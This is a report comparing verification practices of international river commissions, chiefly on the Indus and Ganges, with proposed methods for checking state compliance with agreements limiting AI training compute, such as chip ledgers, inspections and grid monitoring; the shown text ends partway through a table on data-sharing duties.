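# What shared-river commissions teach about verifying international agreements on AI compute

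## River commissions, AI compute and what verification means

A joint commission is a permanent body that states sharing a river staff to carry out their water treaty. Most of its members are government engineers. They read gauges, exchange flow figures, visit one another's dams and try to settle disagreements before ministers or judges take them up. The United States and Mexico set up theirs in 1889, at first to deal with border changes caused by shifts in the Rio Grande's course. India and Pakistan have had one since 1960, under a treaty that stayed in force through three wars.

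Governments now face a comparable problem with computing power for artificial intelligence (AI). A state that holds back its own largest AI projects may lose ground if a rival secretly carries on. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from the premise that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other. "Compute" means the computing work that goes into training or running an AI model, and the chips that do it. A compute agreement would limit large-scale AI compute or require states to report it to one another. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, so this report compares proposals for AI with decades of minutes, data and disputes from river commissions.

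### Why a shared river needs an agreement

The upstream state on a shared river can hold water back behind a dam, divert it into canals or release it all at once, and the downstream state receives what remains. A dam can therefore benefit one state while harming the other. Timing matters as well as volume, since a farmer who needs water to sow in April has little use for it in August.

Shared rivers also pose an information problem, which matters more for verification. A good gauge at the border can show that the river is low, but not why. From downstream, a drought looks much the same as a closed gate, and only rainfall, reservoir and canal records from the other side can distinguish them.

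The Indus basin had both problems from the start. When Britain partitioned India in August 1947, the new border ran across a single irrigation system, and canals in Pakistan depended on headworks that India now controlled. On 1 April 1948 the Indian province of East Punjab shut off the water to some of those canals. The two countries argued for twelve years, with the World Bank acting as go-between for most of that time, until Jawaharlal Nehru and Mohammad Ayub Khan signed *The Indus Waters Treaty* at Karachi on 19 September 1960.

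The negotiators gave each state three whole rivers instead of splitting the flow of every river. India has unrestricted use of the eastern rivers (the Sutlej, Beas and Ravi), and Pakistan receives the western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). The western rivers pass through territory that India holds before they reach Pakistan, so India must let them flow. It may still use them for domestic and industrial supply, for purposes such as navigation that return the water, for a specified amount of irrigation, and for hydroelectric power under detailed conditions. India may store water on these rivers only as the treaty's annexes allow. Pakistan must likewise let the Sutlej and the Ravi flow, with small exceptions, where they enter Pakistan before crossing the border for the last time.

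Pakistan had to replace the water it was giving up from the eastern rivers. It got a ten-year transition period, which it could extend to thirteen years at most, and India paid £62,060,000 towards the new works in ten annual instalments.

The treaty counts an obstruction as "interference with the waters" only if it changes the daily volume of flow "within the practical range of measurement". The drafters wrote the limits of their instruments into the rule so that nobody could allege a breach too small for any gauge to register. It is sensible to do the same in any agreement that somebody will later have to check.

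More than 300 million people live off the Indus basin, according to Chatham House's *India and Pakistan still cannot agree to restore the Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). UNECE's *Practical Guide for the Development of Agreements or Other Arrangements* (2021), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, reports that only 24 of the 153 countries with shared waters had cooperative arrangements covering all of them. The commissions we can study come from states that managed to agree, so they offer limited evidence about states that have not.

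### Joint commissions, courts and inspectorates

The Permanent Indus Commission consists of two Commissioners for Indus Waters, one appointed by each government, and has no neutral third member. Each commissioner should ordinarily be a high-ranking engineer competent in hydrology and water use. He represents his own government, which decides his duties and pays his expenses. All notices and data pass between the two commissioners unless a government chooses to raise a matter directly with the other.

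*The Indus Waters Treaty* requires the two commissioners to meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan and normally in November, and also whenever either of them asks. By 1 June each year they report to both governments on the year that ended on 31 March. Once every five years they make a general tour of the rivers to see what each side has built. In between, either commissioner can request a prompt visit to a particular site, and he may bring two advisers. Any question about the treaty's meaning, or about a fact that might amount to a breach, goes to the commissioners first. By the mid-2010s they had held 110 meetings and made 117 tours.

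The inspections cover territory that both states claim. *Pakistan Commissioner for Indus Waters*, a page from Pakistan's water ministry, describes tours on both sides of the border, including in Jammu and Kashmir. Article XI of the treaty helps explain how both governments could allow this. It provides that nothing done under the treaty counts as recognising or waiving any claim beyond those its text expressly covers, so a Pakistani engineer can inspect a dam in Indian-held Kashmir without conceding that the territory is India's.

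Unlike a court, the commission cannot impose a decision on the losing side, because its two members, one Indian engineer and one Pakistani, can only agree or fail to agree. If they fail, the treaty provides for people outside the commission to decide. Technical differences go to a neutral expert, who is also an engineer, and legal disputes go to a Court of Arbitration. The commission is useful before that point, for the many questions that two specialists can settle without a ruling.

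A joint commission also differs from an outside inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, which employs its own inspectors to check what states do with nuclear material. The person who inspects an Indian dam on the Chenab works for the government of Pakistan. He has strong reason to look closely and already knows the river, so the arrangement needs no large organisation behind it. But because he works for an interested party, India can dismiss his findings, and a third country has no particular reason to believe him. His access also depends on India letting him in.

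Four other river systems supply most of the remaining evidence:

- **Ganges.** India is the upstream state here too, this time in relation to Bangladesh. A thirty-year treaty of December 1996 divides the dry-season flow at Farakka, a barrage just inside India, in ten-day periods. A joint committee of officials from both countries observes the flow.
- **Rio Grande and Colorado.** Under a treaty of 1944 the United States delivers Colorado water to Mexico, and Mexico delivers water from tributaries of the Rio Grande to the United States. Each is therefore upstream of the other somewhere. The International Boundary and Water Commission, successor to the body of 1889, has a national section on each side with an engineer at its head.
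- **Mekong.** Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam belong to the Mekong River Commission, which Chatham House credits with joint flood and drought monitoring and with advance notification of major upstream projects. China, where the river rises, is not a member.
- **Columbia.** Canada is upstream and, under a treaty that the two countries signed in 1961, built three dams that reduce floods and raise power output in the United States. The United States owes Canada half of the estimated gain in power. A Permanent Engineering Board with members from both countries reviews the records and reports when operations depart from plan.

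Canada and the United States are the friendliest pair on this list, so what their engineers achieve together is weak evidence of what rivals could achieve. The Indus is a harder test because India and Pakistan, which share it, are rivals.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Over a period that usually lasts weeks or months, computers adjust billions of the model's internal numbers to fit large quantities of text, images or other data. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips do a great many of these operations at the same time. A data centre houses the chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and has the power supply, cooling and fast connections that let them work together as one machine.

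AI compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it. The speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second, and the two quantities are easy to confuse because they share an abbreviation. Water engineers make the same distinction between discharge, measured in cubic metres per second, and the volume that ends up in the reservoir, measured in cubic metres.

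Four factors give the total for a training run:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

The third factor is there because no large cluster runs at its rated speed. Chips wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips, and some fail and need replacing. Take 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, which is about the rating of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. Suppose that they achieve 40% of that peak and run for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Then

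100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

A training run can use fewer chips and still reach the same total compute if it runs for longer. This cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, and a cluster a tenth of its size would pass it after about 290 days. A rule on the size of a training run therefore differs from a rule on the size of a data centre, although a small data centre makes a very large run slow.

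Some of these factors are also easier to observe than others. An inspector can in principle count chips, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. That speed depends on the number format, because the same chip does more operations per second on less precise numbers, so an agreement would have to name a format. The share of peak speed achieved is much harder to see from outside. If an inspector knew everything else about the example above but could only place that share between 20% and 50%, the estimate would range from about 1.6 × 10^26 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. If the limit were 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the inspector could not tell whether the state had complied.

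Finally, the number of chips is only as reliable as the chip ledger, a record of how many AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are.

### What an agreement might limit

The simplest compute agreement would cap the FLOP used in any single training run. Others might cap the number of chips in one place, or set no cap and require states to declare their large data centres and what runs in them. A declaration here is a state's formal report of its own facilities or activities, which others may then check.

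Baker and colleagues consider a broader set of rules on models, data and code, which apply whenever an actor uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Their example is a requirement that developers test a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) for how much it would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. By the formula, 5,000 chips of the kind above running for 90 days perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The scope therefore includes runs about twenty times smaller than the worked example, but still excludes university laboratories and most companies.

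They also caution that, under any proposal of this type, even perfect proof that a developer trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations would not show that the model is safe. They leave open whether the technical rule serves its purpose. River treaties have a milder form of this problem. Chatham House points out that the Indus treaty predates modern climate science and has no way to account for retreating glaciers, so two states could comply with it fully and still run short of water.

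### Where diplomacy stands

Any compute agreement that mattered would have to include the United States and China. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House announced a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), an account of the visit by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists these as item seven of eight.

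The two accounts use different terms for AI. According to the White House fact sheet, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the two sides agreed to call it "super intelligence". Xinhua's English list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is minor in a communiqué, but disagreement over the central term would be a serious defect in a treaty with limits to verify.

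Little is public about how the channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it and what notice each side would give. The closest equivalent on a river is the flood warning. *The Indus Waters Treaty* requires each state to pass on, as early as practicable, any information it has about unusual reservoir releases and flood flows that may affect the other. The treaty specifies the trigger, and a flood is easy to recognize. No one has yet defined an equivalent trigger for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the leaders had finished the summit without a formal AI agreement.

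On November 10th the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a gala in New York that the channel would carry rapid warnings of serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that a week later neither government had explained how this would work.

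*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) suggests that the two leaders remain some way apart on anything more binding. There are signs of movement inside China, where the AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue, according to Thorbecke's column of 1 December, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). But as of 5 December 2026, the two states have agreed to no limit on compute and no duty to report it. They have a forum and the promise of a telephone line. Only their announced understanding on military decisions resembles a promise about conduct, and it has no public text that anyone could check their conduct against.

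### What verification means

Verification means checking whether a state has done what it promised. Baker and colleagues define it in nearly the same way. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses the related word "verifiability" for how far states can determine whether others are complying. Both concepts assume a promise specific enough to break. The checking state also needs evidence that the other side could not simply have made up.

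People often say "monitoring", "transparency" or "enforcement" when they mean verification, which causes a lot of confusion. Monitoring means collecting measurements. A gauge on the Chenab monitors the river whether or not anyone has promised anything about it. Transparency means that a state releases information about itself. Under Article VI of the Indus treaty, India and Pakistan send each other daily figures for rivers, reservoirs and canals in monthly batches, no more than three months late. A declaration of data centres would also be transparency, not verification, until somebody checked it. Verification means checking whether a state is keeping to an agreement, as a Pakistani commissioner does when he walks round an Indian dam and compares what he sees with the design that the treaty permits.

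Enforcement means making a violator stop or penalizing it. The Indus commissioners have no power to do either. Neither can open a sluice gate in the other's country or impose a fine.

On rivers, verification is naturally separate from enforcement, because a gauge cannot stop the water. The two may not be so separate for compute. A chip feature that records what the chip is doing could, with some redesign, also switch it off. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. This caution matters in practice because a government that fears a remote shutdown will refuse the recording device as well as the shutdown feature.

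The same paper divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must establish that declared compute is being used as the state says, and that there is no undeclared compute, whether in a hidden data centre, in chips scattered over many sites or in unaccounted-for work at a known facility. River treaties involve the same two tasks, since a state might misreport the releases from a known reservoir or dig a canal without declaring it. But an undeclared canal reduces the flow at the other state's gauge downstream, while a hidden data centre takes nothing from a neighbouring state.

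Harack and colleagues are more optimistic than Baker and colleagues about how soon verification will be feasible. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort to build and install the equipment. Baker and colleagues expect checks that rely on chips or attached devices to remain open to circumvention until there is substantial progress on a long list of engineering problems. They rate whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closer to ready, but of unclear effectiveness. The two reports conflict less than their tone suggests, since both make success conditional on work that had not yet been done in mid-2025. They also share an author, Miles Brundage, so their agreement is not fully independent.

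Technical methods cannot settle what happens when a state refuses to be checked. Baker and colleagues describe two possible responses in a footnote. Other states could presume that the refusing state is hiding a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a breach. River commissions have had to operate despite refusals, and their records show what followed.

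### Two tests for a river practice

Designers of a compute agreement can assess any practice from the river commissions by asking whether it kept operating when relations between the states turned hostile, and whether the reasons it worked also hold for compute. If the answer to both is yes, the practice carries over.

The first question needs a separate answer for each mechanism, because a treaty can remain in force while parts of it stop. The Indus Waters Treaty continues until the two governments ratify another treaty to end it, yet India has halted its part in carrying it out since April 2025, which it calls abeyance. A treaty's legal survival is therefore poor evidence that its mechanisms still work. Better evidence is that a meeting took place, the month's figures arrived or an inspector was admitted. A mechanism that has only ever served friendly states remains untested in this respect.

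The second question is harder because it requires explaining why a practice lasted, and there is usually more than one possible explanation. Chatham House attributes the long life of the Indus treaty to a shared understanding that cooperation over water could be kept at least partly separate from the wider rivalry. If that is the whole explanation, the prospects for compute are bad, because states are already rivals over AI chips. In 2025 the United States was controlling exports of the best ones to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues note. If a practice lasted instead because each side needed the other's figures to run its own canals, the prospects depend on whether states would need each other's compute figures for their own purposes. If it lasted because the river carried evidence across the border every day, whatever the upstream government wished, a compute agreement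 would need some other source of evidence that a hostile government could not cut off.

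## Joint measurement and inspection

India and Bangladesh distrust each other's river statistics, yet every dry season a joint committee gives both governments the same daily flow figures for the Ganges. The dispute over the river began before Bangladesh became independent. To keep the port of Calcutta navigable, India opened the Farakka Barrage on 21 April 1975, a gated dam 2,240 metres long and about 18 kilometres upstream of the border (Lad and Jaybhaye, *India and the Ganga Waters Treaty*, 2024). A feeder canal takes water from the barrage to the Hooghly, the river on which Calcutta stands. Dry-season flow into Bangladesh fell sharply, according to The Financial Express, a Bangladeshi newspaper.

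### Two gauges, two sets of engineers

The 1996 Ganges treaty between Bangladesh and India relies on measurement at two places. *Letter dated 17 December 1996 from the Permanent Representatives* (Chowdhury and Shah, 1997), which the two countries' representatives sent to the United Nations, contains the treaty's full text. Each government names half the members of a Joint Committee, which posts teams at Farakka and at the Hardinge Bridge, downstream in Bangladesh. The teams at Farakka record three flows every day: the water passing below the barrage towards Bangladesh, the water entering the feeder canal and the water going through the navigation lock. These add up to the water that reached the barrage. The teams at the bridge record how much water arrives there.

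The season runs from 1 January to 31 May, in fifteen periods of about ten days. A formula in the treaty's annex sets each country's share for each period from the average flow at Farakka. India operates the gates, and the readings at the bridge serve as a check on what it released. Averaging over ten days leaves less to dispute, because one bad reading or brief pulse of water changes the result very little.

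Each country sends its own people across the border to measure the Ganges. At the start of January 2026, two officials of India's Central Water Commission travelled to the Hardinge Bridge and four Bangladeshi engineers went to Farakka, according to DT Next's *India, Bangladesh begin joint water measurements as Ganges Treaty enters final year* (2026). This exchange lets rivals accept the same figures, because someone who watched the team take a reading will find it hard to say later that the other country made it up. The method predates the 1996 treaty. *Agreements & MOUs* (Parua, 2010) describes observation teams at the same two places under a 1977 agreement, which lapsed five years later.

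Relations between India and Bangladesh were poor at the time of the January 2026 visit. Transit, trade and other joint arrangements have shrunk or stalled since Bangladesh's former prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, left for India in August 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ganges treaty expiry tests a fragile bilateral relationship* (2026). A Bangladeshi hydrologist told reporters that the authorities had arranged additional security for the Indian team because of "the prevailing situation". The measuring went ahead anyway. On 22 November bdnews24.com's *গঙ্গা চুক্তির বাস্তবায়ন নিয়ে শেষ সভা করল ঢাকা-দিল্লি* (2026) reported that the two sides had held their last meeting on carrying out the treaty, which expires on 12 December 2026. This is decent evidence that joint measurement can survive a diplomatic rupture, but not about whether it could survive a war, since the two countries have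 not fought one.

### Working the formula

The treaty counts water in cusecs, or cubic feet per second. One cusec is about 28 litres per second. The formula has three bands.

| Flow reaching Farakka (cusecs) | Rule for that band | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 70,000 or less: half each | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 72,000 | 70,000 to 75,000: Bangladesh gets 35,000, India the rest | 37,000 | 35,000 |
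| 90,000 | 75,000 or more: India gets 40,000, Bangladesh the rest | 40,000 | 50,000 |

In the driest weeks, from 11 March to 10 May, India and Bangladesh take turns being guaranteed 35,000 cusecs for ten days. If 60,000 cusecs reach Farakka when it is Bangladesh's turn, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India 25,000. In the next period, if the flow is the same, the figures swap. The guarantee affects only the lowest band, since at 72,000 or 90,000 both countries already get at least 35,000.

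The copy that Chowdhury and Shah circulated misprints the start of the top band as 70,000 cusecs and the start of the guarantee as 1 March. The correct figures appear in an answer given in the Parliament of India. A careful reader could have caught the first mistake from the annex alone, because it also applies the formula to the average flows of 1949 to 1988. The average for early March was 74,419 cusecs, of which the annex allots Bangladesh 35,000, as the middle band requires. A compute agreement that contains a formula would benefit from including worked examples too.

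The bands also determine which country loses if the total flow is measured wrongly. Suppose that 90,000 cusecs reach the barrage but only 80,000 are recorded. Bangladesh's entitlement falls from 50,000 to 40,000, and the unrecorded 10,000 can go down the feeder canal. Bangladesh bears the whole loss, so it has a strong reason to want its own engineers beside that canal.

### When the gauges disagree

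More water should reach the Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh than India releases at Farakka, because Article III of the treaty lets India take no more than 200 cusecs between Farakka and the point where both banks are in Bangladesh, and a tributary, the Mahananda, joins the river on the way. *A critical review of the Ganges Water Sharing arrangement* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2019) analysed the records for 1997 to 2016, which cover twenty seasons of fifteen periods each. In 94 of those 300 periods, less water reached the bridge than India had presumably released, according to the summary of the results in *The Ganges Waters Treaty* (Ranjan, 2022). The record was worse in the driest weeks, when Bangladesh did not receive its guaranteed flow in 39 of the 60 periods for which it was due.

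The dispute over missing water began in the spring of 1997, the treaty's first season. Officials in Dhaka doubted India's figure for what it was releasing, despite the joint teams, and India's High Commissioner denied any violation. Outlook India's *Rain To The Rescue* quotes Ainun Nishat, a Bangladeshi professor of water resources who had helped draft the treaty. He thought India might be releasing less than it claimed, people might be withdrawing water between the two points, or the river might be losing water into the ground.

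Seepage looks the least likely of these as a general explanation. Ranjan estimates that groundwater supplies about 30% of the river's volume in summer, so the river generally gains water from the ground in the dry months, although that supply is shrinking. Withdrawals are more plausible, and either country could be making them. Article III caps what India may take on this stretch but does not limit pumping in Bangladesh above the bridge.

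Measurement error could also account for some of the 94 occasions. Suppose each gauge is typically wrong by 5% on a flow of 35,000 cusecs, or 1,750 cusecs. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two readings is typically wrong by 1,750 × √2, or about 2,500 cusecs. When the Mahananda is low and adds less than that, the reading at the bridge can easily be lower than the one at Farakka even if nobody is at fault. The count doesn't measure the size of the gaps, and small gaps deserve much less suspicion than large ones.

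Other researchers judge India less harshly, partly because they make different comparisons. Lad and Jaybhaye studied 2012 to 2021 and found more water at the bridge than India had released at Farakka about four-fifths of the time. They conclude that India has largely kept to the treaty. The shortfalls that Ranjan reports were frequent from 2008 to 2011, just before their data begin, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. *Ganges water treaty dead or just dying* also examined 2008 to 2011, and found that Bangladesh received its proper share in 12 of 15 periods in three of those years and did worse in 2010.

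Dialogue Earth's *Is India sharing the Ganga's water fairly?* compared releases at Farakka with what the treaty required there, so the stretch of river down to the bridge doesn't affect the comparison. Over whole seasons, India released more than the treaty required. In the critical weeks from 2008 onwards, however, it released too little in 17 of 30 guaranteed periods, and in eight of those Bangladesh's shortfall was between 12% and 38%. A shortfall of 38% is too big to blame on the difficulty of setting gates exactly along more than two kilometres of barrage.

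Two gauges can therefore show that water is missing from a stretch of river, but not who took it. A third gauge at the border would separate losses in India from losses in Bangladesh, and one at the mouth of the Mahananda would show how much water that river should add to the flow at the bridge. In any system of accounts, each additional checkpoint similarly narrows down where a loss could have occurred.

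### Above the first gauge

The joint teams measure only the water that reaches Farakka, after canals in Uttar Pradesh, Bihar and other Indian states have drawn from the Ganges upstream. *Ganges Treaty renewal* (Abir, 2026) reports that the Bangladeshi delegation asked for accounts covering the whole basin at four days of technical talks in Kolkata in May 2026. Indian officials replied that population and irrigation demand have changed so much since 1996 that the sharing has to reflect present flows at Farakka. In The Daily Star, a writer who has published a book on the river also complained that the treaty divides the Ganges at an extreme downstream point and has no provision for exchanging information on use further up.

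If new canals take 10,000 cusecs before the river reaches Farakka, a flow of 90,000 there falls to 80,000. Under the formula, India still gets 40,000 at the barrage, plus the canal water, while Bangladesh's share drops from 50,000 to 40,000. Every joint reading would still be correct. In the lowest band, the two countries would split the loss at the barrage, but India would still have the canal water.

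Without agreed records, countries can struggle to resolve disputes, as India and Bangladesh did after flash floods killed 71 people in eastern Bangladesh in August 2024. Bangladesh alleged that releases from India's Dumbur reservoir had made the floods worse, and India blamed the rain. According to South Asian Voices, neither side could produce evidence that would settle the question, and their Joint Rivers Commission has no binding arrangement for sharing data in real time.

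### Inspection tours on the Indus

Somebody has to go and look at what an upstream state is building, because a gauge cannot show it. On the Indus, general tours take place every five years. A commissioner can ask for a visit between tours, and he decides himself which places he needs to see. The treaty requires the visit to be prompt but sets no deadline in days.

Under the Indus Waters Treaty, a commissioner can request a tour of inspection without alleging a breach. The treaty says tours are for ascertaining the facts about the works, so a request doesn't commit the commissioner to anything or insult the other country. That probably helps to explain why India and Pakistan had made 117 tours by the mid-2010s, when the treaty's requirement of one tour every five years would have accounted for only eleven. Most of the rest must have been visits on request or stages of a longer tour. The tours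 have stopped now that the treaty is in abeyance.

A commissioner may inspect physical works such as dams, canals, gates and building sites. This suits rivers well because a dam takes years to build and stays where it is, so an engineer who saw the foundations in one year can return in another to measure the spillway. A lorry can move a rack of AI chips in an afternoon, so inspections of compute can't follow the same slow timetable. The right to ask without accusing does carry over to compute, because it depends only on how the request is worded.

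### A ledger of chips

Several proposals would track the chips themselves, since chips can be moved. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise governments to rely more on tracking chips through the supply chain than on searching for secret data centres. They expect hidden data centres to be hard to find, and advances in distributed training (splitting one training run between several sites) will let many small data centres work as one large one. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow enough to monitor.

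For any one state, the chip ledger is a balance like the one between Farakka and the bridge:

chips held at the start + chips made + chips imported = chips at declared sites + chips in stock or transit + chips exported + chips scrapped + chips unaccounted for

Inspectors can check most of these terms directly, using factory production records, sellers' invoices and counts of the racks at declared sites. The last term can only be calculated by subtraction, so it includes every error in the others, and a clerical error looks the same as theft.

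Small errors matter a great deal here. Suppose that a ledger covers 5 million chips and is accurate to 1%, which would be excellent for a river. The error could hide 50,000 chips. With chips like those in the earlier example, 90 days of work would come to

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The hidden cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP after about 58 days. To rule out a secret run of that size in 90 days, the ledger would have to leave fewer than about 32,000 chips unexplained, or 0.64% of the total. For a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the figure is about 3,200 chips, or 0.064%. An agreement should therefore state the permitted gap as a number of chips, because a fixed percentage would allow more unexplained chips with every year's production.

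Measurement errors matter more for chips than for river water, because diverted water is used up while missing chips accumulate. If 1% of chip production went missing each year for three years, the holder could run all of those chips at once.

Chips are easier to trace than water because each can carry a serial number. With a ledger of those numbers, inspectors who found a shortfall would know which chips to ask about and who had them last. Serial numbers also make sampling easy. If 1% of the chips at a declared site are missing, an inspector who checks 300 places at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty or holds something else, because 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. That chance is nearly the same for a site with 20,000 chips as for one with 200,000. Detecting a loss of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks, which is still much less work than a full count.

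Sampling cannot find chips that were never entered in the ledger, so an agreement also needs to cover factories. Counting only at data centres would repeat Bangladesh's difficulty at Farakka, where water can be withdrawn upstream of the gauge. Inspectors could agree on every count and still miss chips diverted before they reached a data centre. Two-point measurement can work for compute if the first point is the factory gate. The factories may be in a third country, and Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would have to admit inspectors or share its records.

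The second gauge's position is harder to reproduce for chips. The Hardinge Bridge is in Bangladesh, so Bangladesh can keep measuring the river even if India expels Bangladeshi engineers from Farakka. Chip exports are the closest equivalent, because the seller's government knows how many chips left, the buyer's government knows how many arrived, and they can compare the two counts. When a state makes chips and uses them at home, both measuring points are on its own territory, and a rival has no count unless that state lets someone in.

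### Chips that leave the books

Smuggling can introduce errors into the ledger that tracks chips from factory to data centre. A sales record names the first buyer. If that buyer resells to a trader who ships the servers to another country, the ledger still lists them at their original destination, and only a visit will show that they are gone. Scher and Thiergart treat preventing smuggling as a condition for any system of physical inspection, since watching declared sites carefully achieves little if new chips can go elsewhere.

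They also note that export controls make verification easier, because controls concentrate chips in fewer countries and so fewer governments have to take part. That is true, but controls also give buyers a reason to hide what they have. A state that obtained chips in violation of American controls could hardly list them in its first declaration without revealing how it got them, so it would be tempted to leave them out. Negotiators could deal with this by promising not to punish past smuggling of any chip that a state declares by a fixed date. The United States might find that hard to accept, but without such a promise, both sides would be starting from an inventory they know to be false.

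### Counts, cameras and gates

Low-technology chip tracking could start at once if governments allowed it. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors visiting a data centre, counting the chips and installing security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. A more ambitious version would verify each chip's location from the time it takes to answer servers around the world. This would not require inspectors to visit, but anybody who extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

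Arms control offers a precedent for checking what leaves a site. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), an article from Uppsala University, begins with this case. As with the Indus tours, states that were rivals when they agreed to the inspections carried them out themselves.

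The gate at Votkinsk was easier to watch than a data centre's would be, because the inspectors were looking for a ballistic missile, which is too big for a van, while an AI chip fits in a briefcase. Guards at a data centre would have to search everything or accept that some chips could be carried out. The gate would therefore mainly stop removals by the truckload, and random recounts would be needed to catch smaller ones. At a chip factory, inspectors would use the gate to count the chips coming out and compare the total with the shipping records.

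Counting is also easier to staff, because reading serial numbers doesn't require a machine-learning engineer. Andersson Sundén and colleagues worry about staffing because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### Alarms instead of accusations

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and concluded that the decision to inspect a site should not depend on a government's willingness to accuse another. They argue that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspect. They propose a new organisation that would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in the data would automatically trigger an inspection. States could still request inspections, and the largest sites would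 have routine visits.

The Ganges treaty already contains a limited automatic trigger. If the flow at Farakka falls below 50,000 cusecs in any ten-day period, the two governments must consult immediately, without either having to accuse the other. In late March 1997 the flow dropped to 46,000 cusecs, and experts from both sides met in Dhaka but could not agree on a joint statement. An automatic trigger can help by getting rivals to meet, but the Ganges trigger leads only to talks. The Uppsala proposal would send inspectors, who might be able to establish the facts.

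False alarms are the main practical difficulty. If every low reading at the Hardinge Bridge had triggered an inspection, the 94 cases would have meant nearly five inspections each season, some of them caused only by an inaccurate gauge. If 1,000 data centres each sent one reading a day, and one in a thousand innocent readings looked suspicious, inspectors would face about one false alarm a day. They could raise the threshold, but a state that knew the threshold could stay just below it. A graded response would help. Inspectors would first send a query, then request records, and visit only if the answers were poor. A break in the data should also count as an anomaly, because otherwise switching off the meter would be the easiest way to avoid a visit.

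The case for automatic triggers is also weaker between two rivals than in a treaty with many members. Fear of offending a powerful ally of China would not deter the United States from questioning a Chinese data centre, and Pakistan asked for tours of Indian dams without an automatic trigger. In the Uppsala data, 95% of bilateral arrangements use inspectors from the parties themselves, while independent bodies play a much greater role in multilateral treaties. States may not have chosen what works best, but an agreement that began with the United States and China could reasonably start with inspections on request and add automatic triggers as more states joined.

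Such an agreement could also borrow a clause from older bilateral treaties that forbids interference with another state's own means of observation, such as satellites. All ten provisions of this kind in the Uppsala data come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. For compute, satellites are the closest equivalent to a river gauge that a rival state keeps on its own side of the border. They can show large buildings and cooling equipment, but not how many chips are inside.

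A chip's electricity use is harder to hide than the chip itself. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, drew 1.4 kilowatts, the 50,000 hidden chips in the example would need 70 megawatts, which ought to stand out in grid data. Split across ten sites, they would need 7 megawatts at each, which an ordinary factory can use. Grid data is therefore better for finding one large secret site than several small ones. For that reason, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to cover even fairly small data centres.

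A power meter can confirm that the chips at a declared site are busy. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could reveal what the chips are doing if a capable state wanted to disguise it, but they think temporary access to the code would improve the odds by giving inspectors known examples for comparison. Counting chips doesn't show how they are used either, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon. Inspectors need records of the work itself to tell which is happening.

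## Data disclosure and advance notice

Gauges and power meters leave out much of what the operator of a dam or a data centre knows. River treaties oblige states to share some of this information under three duties, which are easier to judge separately. States must share routine data, meaning regular figures on flows, reservoirs and canals. They must warn the other state when a flood or a sudden release is coming. They must also give advance notice of a dam before anyone starts to build it.

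### The Indus timetable

*The Indus Waters Treaty* gives each duty its own deadline.

| Duty | What the state must send | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routine data | Daily river flows, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals | Monthly, within three months; more often on request if needed for operations |
| Warnings | Information on unusual releases and flood flows | As far in advance as practicable |
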